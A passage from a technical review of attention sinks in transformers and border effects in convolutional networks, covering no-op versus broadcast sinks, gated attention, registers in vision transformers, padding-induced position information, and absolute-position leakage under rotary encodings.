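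The objection is stronger where sinks disappear and nothing obvious replaces them. The models trained only on long contexts are one example, although the 64-token measurement makes them hard to interpret. A better example is a variant in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that has no gate but applies RMSNorm to the output of each head. This gives every output a standard length before a fixed learned scale is applied, so a head can't contribute almost nothing on some inputs and much more on others. The variant had a lower perplexity than the ordinary model (5.847 compared with 6.026), whereas it should have done worse if no-ops were indispensable. Li and colleagues found the same with a similar change in much smaller models, where the sinks also largely disappeared.

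So heads don't need to output exactly zero, possibly because a constant output is nearly as good. A head that always adds the same vector when it has nothing to contribute passes on no information about the text, and later layers can learn to subtract or ignore that vector.

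## Whether the sink token also carries information

A head that attends to a sink with a large-norm value vector adds a vector to the residual stream instead of acting as a no-op. That vector may be the same for every input, like a learned constant, or it may vary with the input and carry information. At position 0 of a language model, the causal mask limits this information to the identity of the first token. Image models have no causal mask, so a sink in one could gather information from the whole image.

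### Broadcast and how to detect it

Fesser and colleagues contrast the no-op with broadcast, in which many positions attend to one sink and all receive the same non-negligible vector from it. Both produce a vertical stripe in a plot of the attention matrix, so the researchers use two measurements to determine which one a head performs.

The first measure is the ratio of the length of the sink's value vector to the lengths of other tokens' value vectors in the same head. A ratio near 0 indicates a no-op, and a ratio near 1 is compatible with broadcast.

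The second is the rank of the update, meaning the number of independent directions in what the head adds across all positions. If a sink $s$ receives almost all the attention, the output at position $i$ is

$$o_i \approx \alpha_{is}\, v_s$$

All outputs then point in the same direction and differ only in length, so the update has a rank of about 1. Real updates are never exactly rank 1, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which allows for small deviations:

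$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $U$ is the matrix of all outputs, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ give the strength of each independent direction, with $\sigma_1$ the largest. The stable rank is 1 if 100 positions all receive the same vector, and 2 if 50 of them instead receive a perpendicular vector of the same length.

Adding the same vector to every token leaves the difference between any two of them unchanged, so broadcast doesn't necessarily make tokens harder to tell apart.

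### A task that requires broadcast

Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 32 random vectors to test whether training produces broadcast when a task requires it. In each sequence, the source was the vector with the largest component along a fixed direction. The model had to add a rotated copy of the source to every position, which required finding the source and passing its content to all the other positions.

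Both layers learned to attend to the source, which received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. The researchers then changed the source's value vector in the second layer without changing the attention weights. In one test, they replaced it with the value vector of another sequence's source. If the value vector carries the content, the output should then be what the task would require if the original sequence had that other source.

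| Source's value vector in the second layer | Error for the original source | Error for the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Replaced by the other source's value | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Replaced by an ordinary value from the other sequence | 2.01 | 2.12 |
| Set to zero | 3.07 | 3.15 |

The second row shows that the sink's value vector carries the specific content the task requires. The same replacement in the first layer lowered the error for the other source only from 1.91 to 1.87, although zeroing that layer's value vector raised the original error to 4.37. A computation can therefore depend heavily on a sink that doesn't carry the content the model passes on. Zeroing a value vector tests only whether the model depends on it, while swapping it between inputs also tests whether it carries input-specific information.

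### Two kinds of sink in DINOv2

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many models add a CLS token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Any token can attend to any other, so no token is restricted to attending only to itself. Sinks still form on the CLS token or on certain patches, and in some models the residual stream vectors of these patches have norms many times larger than those of other patches.

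In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues interpreted such patches as workspaces where the model collects and redistributes global information. They added registers, extra learned tokens that represent no part of the image, to give the model a dedicated place to do this.

Fesser and colleagues applied their two measurements to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The model's sinks fell into two clusters, mostly in different layers. In the early and middle layers, the value vectors of sinks were less than a fifth of the usual length, as in a no-op. In deeper layers, the value vectors had normal length and the updates had a stable rank of about 1, as in broadcast.

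Interventions on several pretrained vision transformers supported this division. For sinks of the first kind, setting the value vector to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image barely changed the final patch vectors. Inserting an ordinary value or blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. These heads thus depend on having a sink to attend to and on its value being small.

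For sinks of the second kind, zeroing the value had a large effect, but replacing it with the value from another image had a much smaller effect. These sinks therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image, unlike in the artificial task. This weakens the idea that they are workspaces for information about the image, at least in the heads tested. They resemble a learned constant that the head can add in varying amounts.

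A sink token with a constant value vector could still transfer some information, because the attention weights on it can vary. If one patch attends to the sink with a weight of 0.9 and another with a weight of 0.3, the first receives three times as much of the constant vector, and later layers could use the difference.

Registers take over both roles. In a version of DINOv2 with four registers, the sinks moved to the registers, which received nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on patches and the CLS token. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group had value vectors of normal length and updates with a rank of about 1.

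### What happens when heads have a gate

If some sinks perform no-ops and others broadcast, a gate that lets a head switch itself off should replace only the no-op sinks. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a large vision transformer. Two had a global pathway. In each layer, this pathway computes a weighted average of all tokens and adds it to every token, without using any position as a hub. A penalty discouraged the attention heads in these two versions from adding a shared vector themselves.

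| Version | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| With gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| With global pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| With gates and global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gates removed the no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became far more common. The global pathway reversed most of that increase. Fewer sinks did not mean higher accuracy, since the version with the fewest performed worst.

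These counts are small. With 23 layers of 16 heads each, 3.80 sinks per image means about 1% of the heads had one. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two with a global pathway also started from different initial settings. In this experiment they classified sinks by the length of the value vector alone, without checking the rank of the update.

In Sun and colleagues' language models, by contrast, gates removed most sinks. The sink rate would have included new sinks anywhere in the first half of the text, so it should have stayed higher if broadcast sinks had replaced the no-ops there. This suggests that sinks in ordinary language models mostly perform no-ops, though nobody has applied the value and rank measurements to those gated models.

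### Different mechanisms in five vision transformers

Sinks in vision transformers also differ in how they form. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares DINOv2 with four other models: Depth Anything V2, which estimates distances and started from DINOv2's weights; CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions; and DiT, which generates images. The table shows how much more attention the strongest sink receives than the median token, and how much larger the norm of the residual stream is at sink tokens than at other tokens.

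| Model | Location of the sinks | Attention ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Four corner patches, the same in every image | 292 | 48 |
| Depth Anything V2 | The same four patches | 200 | 40 |
| CLIP | CLS token, and in the middle layers patches that vary by image | 110 | No increase |
| SigLIP | Four fixed patches in the bottom-left corner | 353 | 5.6 |
| DiT | Weak and temporary | 3.7 | 1.17 |

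Like GPT-2, DINOv2 starts from learned positional embeddings. Swapping the embeddings of the corner patches with those of patches in the centre cut the total attention to the corner from 80.3 to 1.7 and raised the total to the centre from 1.0 to 79.8. A feed-forward block in layer 8 makes the sink vectors about 52 times longer, much as an early feed-forward block lengthens the sink vectors in Llama.

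The long vectors don't cause the sinks in DINOv2. Attention concentrates on the corner patches starting in the first layer, well before their vectors grow. Swapping key directions between sinks and other tokens moved 99% of the attention, while swapping only key lengths changed it by less than 2%.

After layer 8, the sink vectors all point in exactly the same direction. This could explain why Fesser and colleagues saw little effect when they swapped sink values between images, although they used a larger version of the model.

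CLIP relies on a different component, a learned vector added only to the CLS token. Setting this vector to zero removed 99% of the attention to the CLS token. SigLIP has the same purpose as CLIP but no CLS token, and its sinks form on fixed patches, as in DINOv2. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the mechanism. In DiT, near-zero gates weaken the output of every block, which prevents the gradual build-up that creates sinks in the other models.

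In the same comparison, zeroing up to eight of CLIP's patch sinks left accuracy at 54.0% to 54.7%, compared with 54.2% before. The comparison concluded that these sinks have no function, but no-op sinks would be expected to give the same result, because their values are already close to zero. The result shows that the patches carry nothing CLIP needs for classification, but it doesn't show that the model could do without sinks.

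### What the first token transmits in language models

Ruscio and colleagues tested whether sinks in language models collect information about the text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the topic of a Wikipedia passage from the residual stream at one position. There were four possible topics, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. At the strongest sinks, where one head gave up to 99% of its attention, accuracy was 21.9%. Accuracy reached about 41% at the best positions, but each of these received less than 1% of any head's attention on average.

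This result was predictable for a sink at position 0, because that token can attend only to itself and so receives no information from the rest of the text. The probes were also noisy, since accuracy on 64 passages varies by about five percentage points by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe scored 31% at the BOS token, even though that token's vector is identical in every passage and can't reveal the topic.

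Qwen-2.5-3B has no BOS token, so position 0 holds whatever token the text starts with. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded what the heads that attend most to position 0 output at position 64. For each head, they found the direction in which its output varied most and measured how much of that variation the identity of the first token explained. In two heads of layer 5, it explained 91% and 86%. In a third head, it explained only 17%, and the probes for deeper layers didn't give reliable results.

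These percentages apply to one direction per head, which made up 60% of the total variation in the first head and 34% in the second. Only the first token changed between prompts, so all the variation comes from it. The test shows that the heads pass on some information about that token, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

This finding may be consistent with the near-constant vectors that normalisation produces at sinks with massive activations. Normalisation shrinks the token's own content relative to the massive channels but does not remove it. A value matrix with small weights for those channels and large weights for the others could recover some of that content.

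In Llama and Mistral, the BOS token is always the same, so the heads that attend most to it can transmit only a constant. In Llama-3.2-1B, the outputs of these heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 across texts, compared with 0.14 for other heads. In Qwen, the values were 0.40 and 0.49, so the heads that attended most to the first token were no more consistent than the rest.

### A bias or a frame of reference

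One explanation is that the first-token sink substitutes for a missing parameter. Most attention heads have no constant key and value, so training builds them from a token that is always available. Two findings support this explanation. The GPT-2 model formed no massive activations once every head had an extra learned key and value, and the output in Llama and Mistral is constant. A no-op is the special case in which the constant value is close to zero. The explanation fits the Qwen heads less well, because a parameter wouldn't change with the first word of the text.

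Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, proposed instead that sinks are reference points in a coordinate system. In their account, the model relates tokens to each other by comparing each of them with the sink. For "The cat chased the mouse", they suggest that "mouse" gives BOS 30% to 40% of its attention, and that BOS links it to "cat". They distinguish three arrangements:

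- Llama, Mistral and Gemma have a single reference point at BOS.
- Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, which each receive 10% to 15% of the attention.
- BERT and XLM-RoBERTa use the start of the text in early layers and the end in later ones.

With rotary encodings, attention scores depend only on the difference between the query's and key's rotations, and giving the first token's key a random rotary index barely weakened the sink in most models. This conflicts with *What are you sinking?*, which attributes the first token's role to rotary encodings because they rotate its key by an angle of zero.

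The description of Qwen is also doubtful. The same researchers later found heads in Qwen-2.5-3B that give position 0 nearly all their attention. Under the causal mask, BOS contains no information about "cat", so it can't pass any to "mouse".

The paper's conference slides present early training as further evidence, because attention matrices became measurably different from random ones within the first eight training steps. But this difference does not show that sinks had formed, and in Gu and colleagues' small model, sinks appeared only between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

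It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the key at position 0 is stable enough to serve as a point of comparison. Su and colleagues describe methods that use it this way. One method treats tokens as more informative when their vectors are nearly perpendicular to the sink's. These methods show that researchers can use the sink as a reference point, but not that the model does.

### Catch, tag and release

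The bias and reference-frame accounts compete to explain the same sinks. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, are mainly concerned with different ones, which form later in a text and depend on its content. They accept that the earlier explanations may be right about the first token. In their account, a later sink does three things:

1. It catches the attention of the tokens that follow it.
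2. It tags them, because each of them receives the sink's value vector.
3. It releases them into the residual stream, where later layers can find them by the tag.

They prove that a two-layer attention model can use this method to average the numbers that follow a separator. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, where the second entry is reserved for the tag, and the separator starts as $(0, -100)$. For the sequence 4, 7, separator, 2, 6, the first layer works as follows:

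| Token | Attends to | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Itself | (4, 0) |
| 7 | The two numbers so far | (7, 0) |
| Separator | Itself | (0, 0) |
| 2 | Separator | (2, 99) |
| 6 | Separator | (6, 99) |

The attention weights for the last three tokens are extremely close to 0 or 1. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large second entry and returns the average of their first entries, which is 4. The separator's value vector is the same in every sequence, yet it conveys information because only the tokens after the separator receive it. A sink at position 0 can't divide a text this way if all tokens attend to it equally.

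The evidence from real models is less direct. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, two sinks divided the text, and the head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters were visible in layer 17. Blocks can only add to the residual stream, so a tag persists unless a later block cancels it. The clusters therefore don't show that anything uses the tag.

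Zhang and colleagues also compared three methods that compress Phi-3 by removing half of its weights. Two common methods lost some of the sinks, while the third, which preserves certain simple patterns in the weight matrices, kept them. All three compressed models scored similarly on a test of general knowledge when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the model that kept its sinks scored higher than the other two. This would make sense if tags help a model separate one example from the next, but the compression methods also change much else in the model besides the sinks.

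*Attention Sinks*, the later version of the paper, reports that probes could read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This is consistent with the topic probes performing at chance, because a period in the middle of a text can attend to the statement before it, while the first token has no earlier text to attend to. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* also suggests that some sinks in language models carry information, because its classifier, which detects false output from attention patterns, relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors.

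### Writing the prompt into the BOS token

If the first token (BOS) lacks information only because of the causal mask, lifting the mask should let it carry some. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) tests this in language models and vision-language models. At one layer, while the model processes the prompt, the BOS token can attend to all the other tokens. Every other token keeps its usual mask, and the weights don't change.

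The BOS vector had been almost identical for all prompts, but it now differed between them. To test whether each BOS vector was specific to its prompt, the researchers compared it with the average vector of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. At the best layer, the closest average came from the same prompt 68% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

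The sink also weakened, as expected if heads rely on a constant key there. The share of attention going to BOS fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.6% on four image tasks for Qwen and from 56.2% to 60.9% on four text tasks for Llama. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model and task using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the final test.

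The larger gain came with the smaller drop in attention, so weakening the sink can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of weakening the sink from that of the added information. Giving BOS the summary of a different prompt would help separate the two. If accuracy still rose, the summary's content would not be the reason.

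## Border units in convolutional networks and the first token

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every location, but it is translation equivariant only if the image has no borders. In networks trained on real images, some units respond only near the edge, even though their weights are the same everywhere. Language models behave similarly at the start of a text.

### How zero padding marks the edge

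A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on both sides of each pixel, but the outermost pixels have a neighbour on only one side. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input.

Suppose a filter adds up three neighbouring pixels, and its input is a row of six ones. Padding the row with a zero at each end gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, so the filter outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. If a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-y)$ from each output $y$, it produces 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. It is a border unit because it fires only at the two ends. The six input pixels are identical, so the difference can only come from the padding.

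Applying the filter again, with new zeros at the ends each time, moves the influence of the border inward by one pixel per layer.

| Layer | Output | Value far from any edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 13, 22, 26, 26, 22, 13 | 27 |

After three layers the border has affected every pixel in the row. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) describes the same test on the architecture of a network for pulse signals, with ones as input and averaging filters in place of the learned weights. The padding had little effect in the first three layers, but after the fifth it had changed more than half of the outputs.

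The edge is visible in these examples because ones differ from zeros. A black image's pixels are all zero, so there is no such contrast in the first layer. But each layer also adds learned constants, so the second layer receives non-zero values surrounded by zeros. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector and averaged the activations in each layer. The first layer's map was uniform, but the second layer's map differed in a border one pixel wide, which thickened in later layers.

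### Individual border units

Published descriptions of individual border units are rare. Most come from *Padding Aware Neurons* by Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), who searched three image classifiers for such units by comparing each filter's activations in the outermost rows and columns with those in the rest of the image.

Ordinary edge detectors complicate this search because they can also respond to the edge between the zeros and the image content. The researchers therefore also compared the border activations with only the most extreme interior values, and counted a filter as a border unit if its border activations still stood out.

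| Network | Border units | Share of filters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

The counts depend on the threshold, and a slightly weaker one gave 193 units in ResNet-50. About three quarters of the units respond to a single side of the image, most often the bottom. Three units in ResNet-50 show how much they vary:

- Unit 41 in layer Conv3_1 has unusually low activations at all four borders. It also distinguishes the top and bottom from the sides, and the corners from both.
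- Unit 67 in layer Conv2_1 has high activations at the left and right borders, especially the left. At the top and bottom it behaves as it does in the interior.
- Unit 158 in layer Conv3_2 fires in the second row from the top. Its filter is only three pixels wide and can't reach the padding from there, so the signal must come from an earlier layer, like the value of 8 in the second row of the worked example.

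All three lost their response to the border when the researchers replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the nearby pixels.

To measure how much the classifier relies on such units, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only the 81 border units of ResNet-50 to mirrored padding. The average probability of the class "drum" fell by 9%, and that of "cheetah" rose by 10%. The same change to 81 randomly chosen filters had much less effect. However, only 67 of the 5,000 images with the largest differences in output received a different label.

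### Answers that depend on location

A network can use border effects even when location should be irrelevant to its task. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained small networks to identify which of two squares, one red and one green, was on the left against a black background. In training, the squares were near the top whenever the red one was on the left and near the bottom whenever the green one was. One test set kept this arrangement, and another reversed it.

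The networks had four convolutional layers followed by global max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each channel and discards its location. If the layers were equivariant, accuracy should be the same on both test sets. The table compares four ways of handling the border. Its second column shows how many times a three-pixel filter covers each pixel in a row of six.

| Border handling | Coverage of six pixels | Accuracy, same locations | Accuracy, reversed locations |
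|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 8.4% means that the zero-padded network answered mostly by location.

The result of max pooling can depend on a feature's location because some filter responses fall outside the output. Suppose a filter copies the pixel to the right of its centre, and a row contains the only bright pixel. If that pixel is at the right end, its copy appears one position to the left, and the maximum is 1. If it is at the left end, its copy would fall outside the output, so the maximum is 0.

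Circular padding fills the gap with pixels from the opposite side of the image, so the lost copy reappears on that side. Full convolution adds enough zeros for the output to extend past the image and include the lost copy. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the lower accuracy of circular padding to the unrelated content it places side by side.

They also tested how far from the border a network can determine location. They placed a small photograph in the top left or bottom right of a black square, added a black margin around the square, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a margin of 128 pixels. In a standard 224 by 224 photograph, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

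ResNet-18 halves the resolution of its maps five times, so one step in the deepest layers spans 32 pixels of the original image. One step per layer can therefore be fast enough, even though the network has only 18 layers.

Removing the location cue helps most when data are scarce. With 50 training images per class, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full dataset, the network performed about equally well with or without full convolution.

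### Reading position from a network's features

A network may also contain position information that it doesn't need for its task. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, froze two trained image classifiers and added a small read-out layer without padding. They trained this layer to produce the same gradient for every input, from dark on the left to bright on the right. The layer can do this only if the features it reads vary with horizontal position.

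The measure of success was rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted brightness puts all locations in the right order. On photographs, the correlation was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the read-out layer received the image itself. On plain white images, the two networks reached 0.87 and 0.99. White images contain no clues to location, so the information must come from how the networks process the border.

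The correlation increased with depth in VGG-16, from 0.10 for the first group of layers to 0.66 for the fifth, as expected if the border's influence spreads inward. Later groups also have more channels, which makes read-out easier, but the correlation still rose from 0.61 to 0.66 between the fourth and fifth groups, which have the same number of channels.

Removing all padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. Because the network was trained with padding, some of the drop may reflect general damage. Islam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a smaller, five-layer network separately with each kind of padding. Besides the left-to-right gradient, they used a second target picture with a bright spot in the centre.

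| Padding | Correlation, left-to-right gradient | Correlation, central spot |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Partial convolution | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Copies of the edge pixels | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Mirrored pixels | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Partial convolution still pads with zeros but scales up the result to make up for the missing pixels.

This experiment and Kayhan and van Gemert's measure different things, so these results don't contradict their finding that the network without padding depended most on location. Without padding, a row of ones produces only threes, so nothing marks the edge and a read-out layer has little to detect. But a network without padding also loses some of its responses to an object near the edge, which changes the pooled answer.

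The same distinction applies to full convolution, which turns a row of ones into 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, so the border remains easy to detect. Full convolution does ensure that an object on a black background produces the same responses wherever it is.

### Position after global pooling

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its average. Information about position can survive this step. If a channel responds only to objects near the left edge, its average is high only when an object is there, so which channel is active indicates where the object is.

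In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested this by placing small photographs in the cells of a black grid. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify a photograph's cell directly from the network's pooled channels. In a second network, they randomly shuffled the pooled channels before the final layer, which removed the information about which value came from which channel.

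| Grid | Accuracy, channels in order | Accuracy, channels shuffled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 11.1% |
| 5 by 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 4.0% |
| 7 by 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 2.0% |

Information about position therefore depends mainly on which channels are active. Some of this information survives shuffling, perhaps because the total activation also varies with location. On the largest grid, shuffling lowered object recognition accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%.

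Networks with mirrored padding also located the photograph perfectly, so zero padding isn't the only possible source of position information. Alsallakh and colleagues explain why other kinds of padding can provide it too. They counted the paths from each input pixel to the output and found that one common form of mirroring, which doesn't repeat the outermost pixel, gives border pixels fewer paths and pixels slightly further in more paths.

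Islam and colleagues then looked for channels that encode position in DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2,048 pooled channels by how much each changed when they flipped the image horizontally. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the network's score for overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while doing the same to 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%.

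The comparison may overstate the importance of position, because ranking by absolute change favours channels with large activations, which may matter more for other reasons. A more specific result is that channels selected for responding to pedestrians on the left affected the left half of the scene more than channels selected for the right did.

### Blind spots and anchors

Border effects can make a detector miss clearly visible objects. The traffic-light detector studied by Alsallakh and colleagues detected a light with high confidence in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. In a horizontal band near the top of the image, border effects raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light", which was only 7% for one clearly visible light.

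Switching to mirrored padding that repeats the outermost pixel made lights in the band detectable again. Retraining with this padding raised average precision from 49.6% to 57.0% when a detection had to overlap the true location by at least half.

Border effects also differ between the sides of an image. When a layer halves a map of even width, the filter may use the padding on the left and top but skip it on the right and bottom. This happens in all five halving layers of ResNet when the input is the standard 224 by 224 pixels. An input of 225 by 225 pixels avoids it, because $225 = 7 \cdot 2^5 + 1$. Adding one row and one column of padding to the input raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in five classifiers.

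The border apparently helps convolutional diffusion models arrange the images they generate. These models turn random noise into an image step by step, and *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) predicts their output from patches of the training images. In this theory, zero padding limits a corner of the new image to patches from training corners, and an edge to patches from matching edges. When Kamb and Ganguli instead trained models on handwritten digits with circular padding, the results looked more like texture and less like separate digits.

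### Absolute position in attention

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri measured a similar leak of position information in transformers with rotary encodings. These encodings make attention depend on the distance between two tokens, so a head should not distinguish tokens 50 and 53 from tokens 100 and 103 if their contents are the same. Ruscio and colleagues tested this by fitting two models to each head:

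$$s_{ij} \approx f(i-j), \qquad s_{ij} \approx f(i-j) + a\,i + b\,j$$

The first predicts the score between query $i$ and key $j$ from their distance alone, with a separate free value for every distance. The second also uses the two absolute positions. If $R^2$ is the share of variation that a model explains, the leakage is

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{distance}}$$

For example, if distance explains 60% of the variation and adding the positions raises this to 61.4%, the leakage is 0.014, which is about the average in Llama-3.2-3B. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, leakage was about the same on ordinary text as on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on meaning.

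One of the two sources that Ruscio and colleagues identify is the causal mask, which limits how many terms the softmax adds up. If a head gives a score of 0 to the current token and the two before it, and extremely low scores to all others, the exponentials add up to 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 for the first six queries, much like the row of ones at its left edge. The weight that each token gives itself is 1, then 0.5, then 0.33 from the third token on. The first two positions are therefore recognisable even though the scores depend only on distance.

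The other source is the residual stream, which can contain position information that earlier layers added. To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from trained models and measured the leakage again. They attribute the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the reduction to the mask.

| Model | Queries | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Share attributed to mask |
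|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | All | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 91% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | All | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First five | 0.296 | 0.114 | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | First five | 0.254 | 0.050 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | First five | 0.313 | 0.161 | 49% |

The leakage is concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, it drops from 0.296 for the first five queries to 0.080 for the next seven and 0.003 beyond position 200. This fits how softmax normalizes scores, since adding an equally scored token increases the denominator by half when there are already two tokens but by only 1% when there are a hundred.

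The exact split is less certain, because Ruscio and colleagues define the measure on scores before the softmax, which the softmax total can't affect. The split would mean what they suggest only if they measured the weights after the softmax. Otherwise, removing the mask must have lowered the leakage indirectly, by changing what the residual stream contains.

The layer-by-layer results also conflict with the table. In Mistral, the residual stream accounts for about half or more of the leakage in every layer, yet the table leaves it only 12% overall. No way of averaging the layers can explain this, because the overall share can't be lower than the lowest layer's share. The two sets of results must come from different calculations.

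Unlike the border signal, the leakage has no obvious location in the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the 52 heads that attend most to position 0 reduced the leakage by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads. Removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced it by 3%.

### Comparing the border with position 0

The table compares border effects with the attention sink at position 0.

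| | Image border | Position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Padding, or missing filter positions | Causal mask |
| Extent | A band along each edge that widens with depth | Usually one position, at the start only |
| Reach | A few pixels further in each layer | Every later token within one layer |
| Main function | Information about location | Letting heads do nothing |
| Removal | A different kind of padding | Gates or a replacement for softmax |

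Border units in a convolutional network and the first token in a transformer use the same weights as other positions but produce different results because they lack neighbours on one side. Peng and colleagues conclude that the sink at position 0 needs no meaningful content, and a border unit doesn't either. But the two kinds of network treat missing neighbours differently. A zero-padded convolution counts them as zeros, so the border is easy to detect in a uniform image. Softmax divides by a total that includes only the available tokens, so Llama models can't distinguish the first token from later ones when a text repeats a single token.

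Partial convolution is closer to softmax, because its rescaling turns the whole row of ones into threes. Yet Islam and colleagues could read position from it as easily as from ordinary zero padding, possibly because an average over fewer pixels varies more. The same effect may help Llama models recognise position 0.

A three-pixel-wide filter touches the padding at 1.8% of locations on a 224 by 224 map and at 49% of locations on the 7 by 7 map at the end of a ResNet. In a transformer, the mask determines how many positions are affected. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments with small attention networks that had no positional encodings. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, and the sink formed there. With a prefix mask, the first few tokens can attend to one another but not to the rest of the text, and sinks formed on all of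 them.

In a convolutional network, a border pixel affects only its neighbours in the next layer, whereas in a transformer every later token can attend directly to position 0. Counting the paths through two layers from each of six positions to all outputs shows this difference.

| Network | Paths from each of six places |
|---|---|
| Zero-padded convolution, three-pixel filter | 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
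| Causal attention | 21, 15, 10, 6, 3, 1 |

A pixel at the border thus has less influence than one in the middle, but the first token has more than any other. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how this advantage grows with depth in a long text, assuming even attention and no residual connections. After $H$ layers, a token at fraction $x$ of the text has an influence of

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

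With three layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has about 44 times the influence of one in the middle. The paper overstates this result by calling it the true origin of attention sinks. Every query in this model spreads its attention evenly, so no position is a sink, however much influence it has. Gated language models also have a causal mask but almost no sinks.

Border units help a network locate objects, whether or not the task requires it. Attending to position 0 usually lets a head avoid changing the residual stream, which has nothing to do with location. The two are most similar in that both act as a fixed reference. Borders anchor the layout of generated digits, and position 0 gives attention heads a constant key.

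Mirrored padding stopped the border units that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues examined from activating, without retraining, because it removed the contrast those units respond to. A model that generates text from left to right has no comparable fix, since nothing comes before the first token. Gates remove most sinks by giving heads another way to contribute nothing to the output, but position 0 still attends only to itself. In GPT-2, where the sink depends on a positional embedding, Ran-Milo and colleagues could remove the sink by replacing that embedding, while leaving the mask in place.

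Trained networks also depend less on border effects than on first-token effects. Changing the padding of ResNet-50's border units altered few of its predictions, while dropping the first tokens from Llama-2's cache made the model unusable.

Border effects in convolutional networks most closely resemble the leakage of absolute position in transformers. Both arise because an operation covers fewer neighbours near an edge, and both fade with distance from it. Attention sinks have the same origin, but they have no counterpart in an ordinary convolutional network, where no operation gives every pixel input from the same distant place.

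## Whether one circuit is repeated at every position

Convolutional networks and transformers both show that shared weights don't guarantee that every position does the same job. The replication claim therefore needs a second assumption, about what each position receives:

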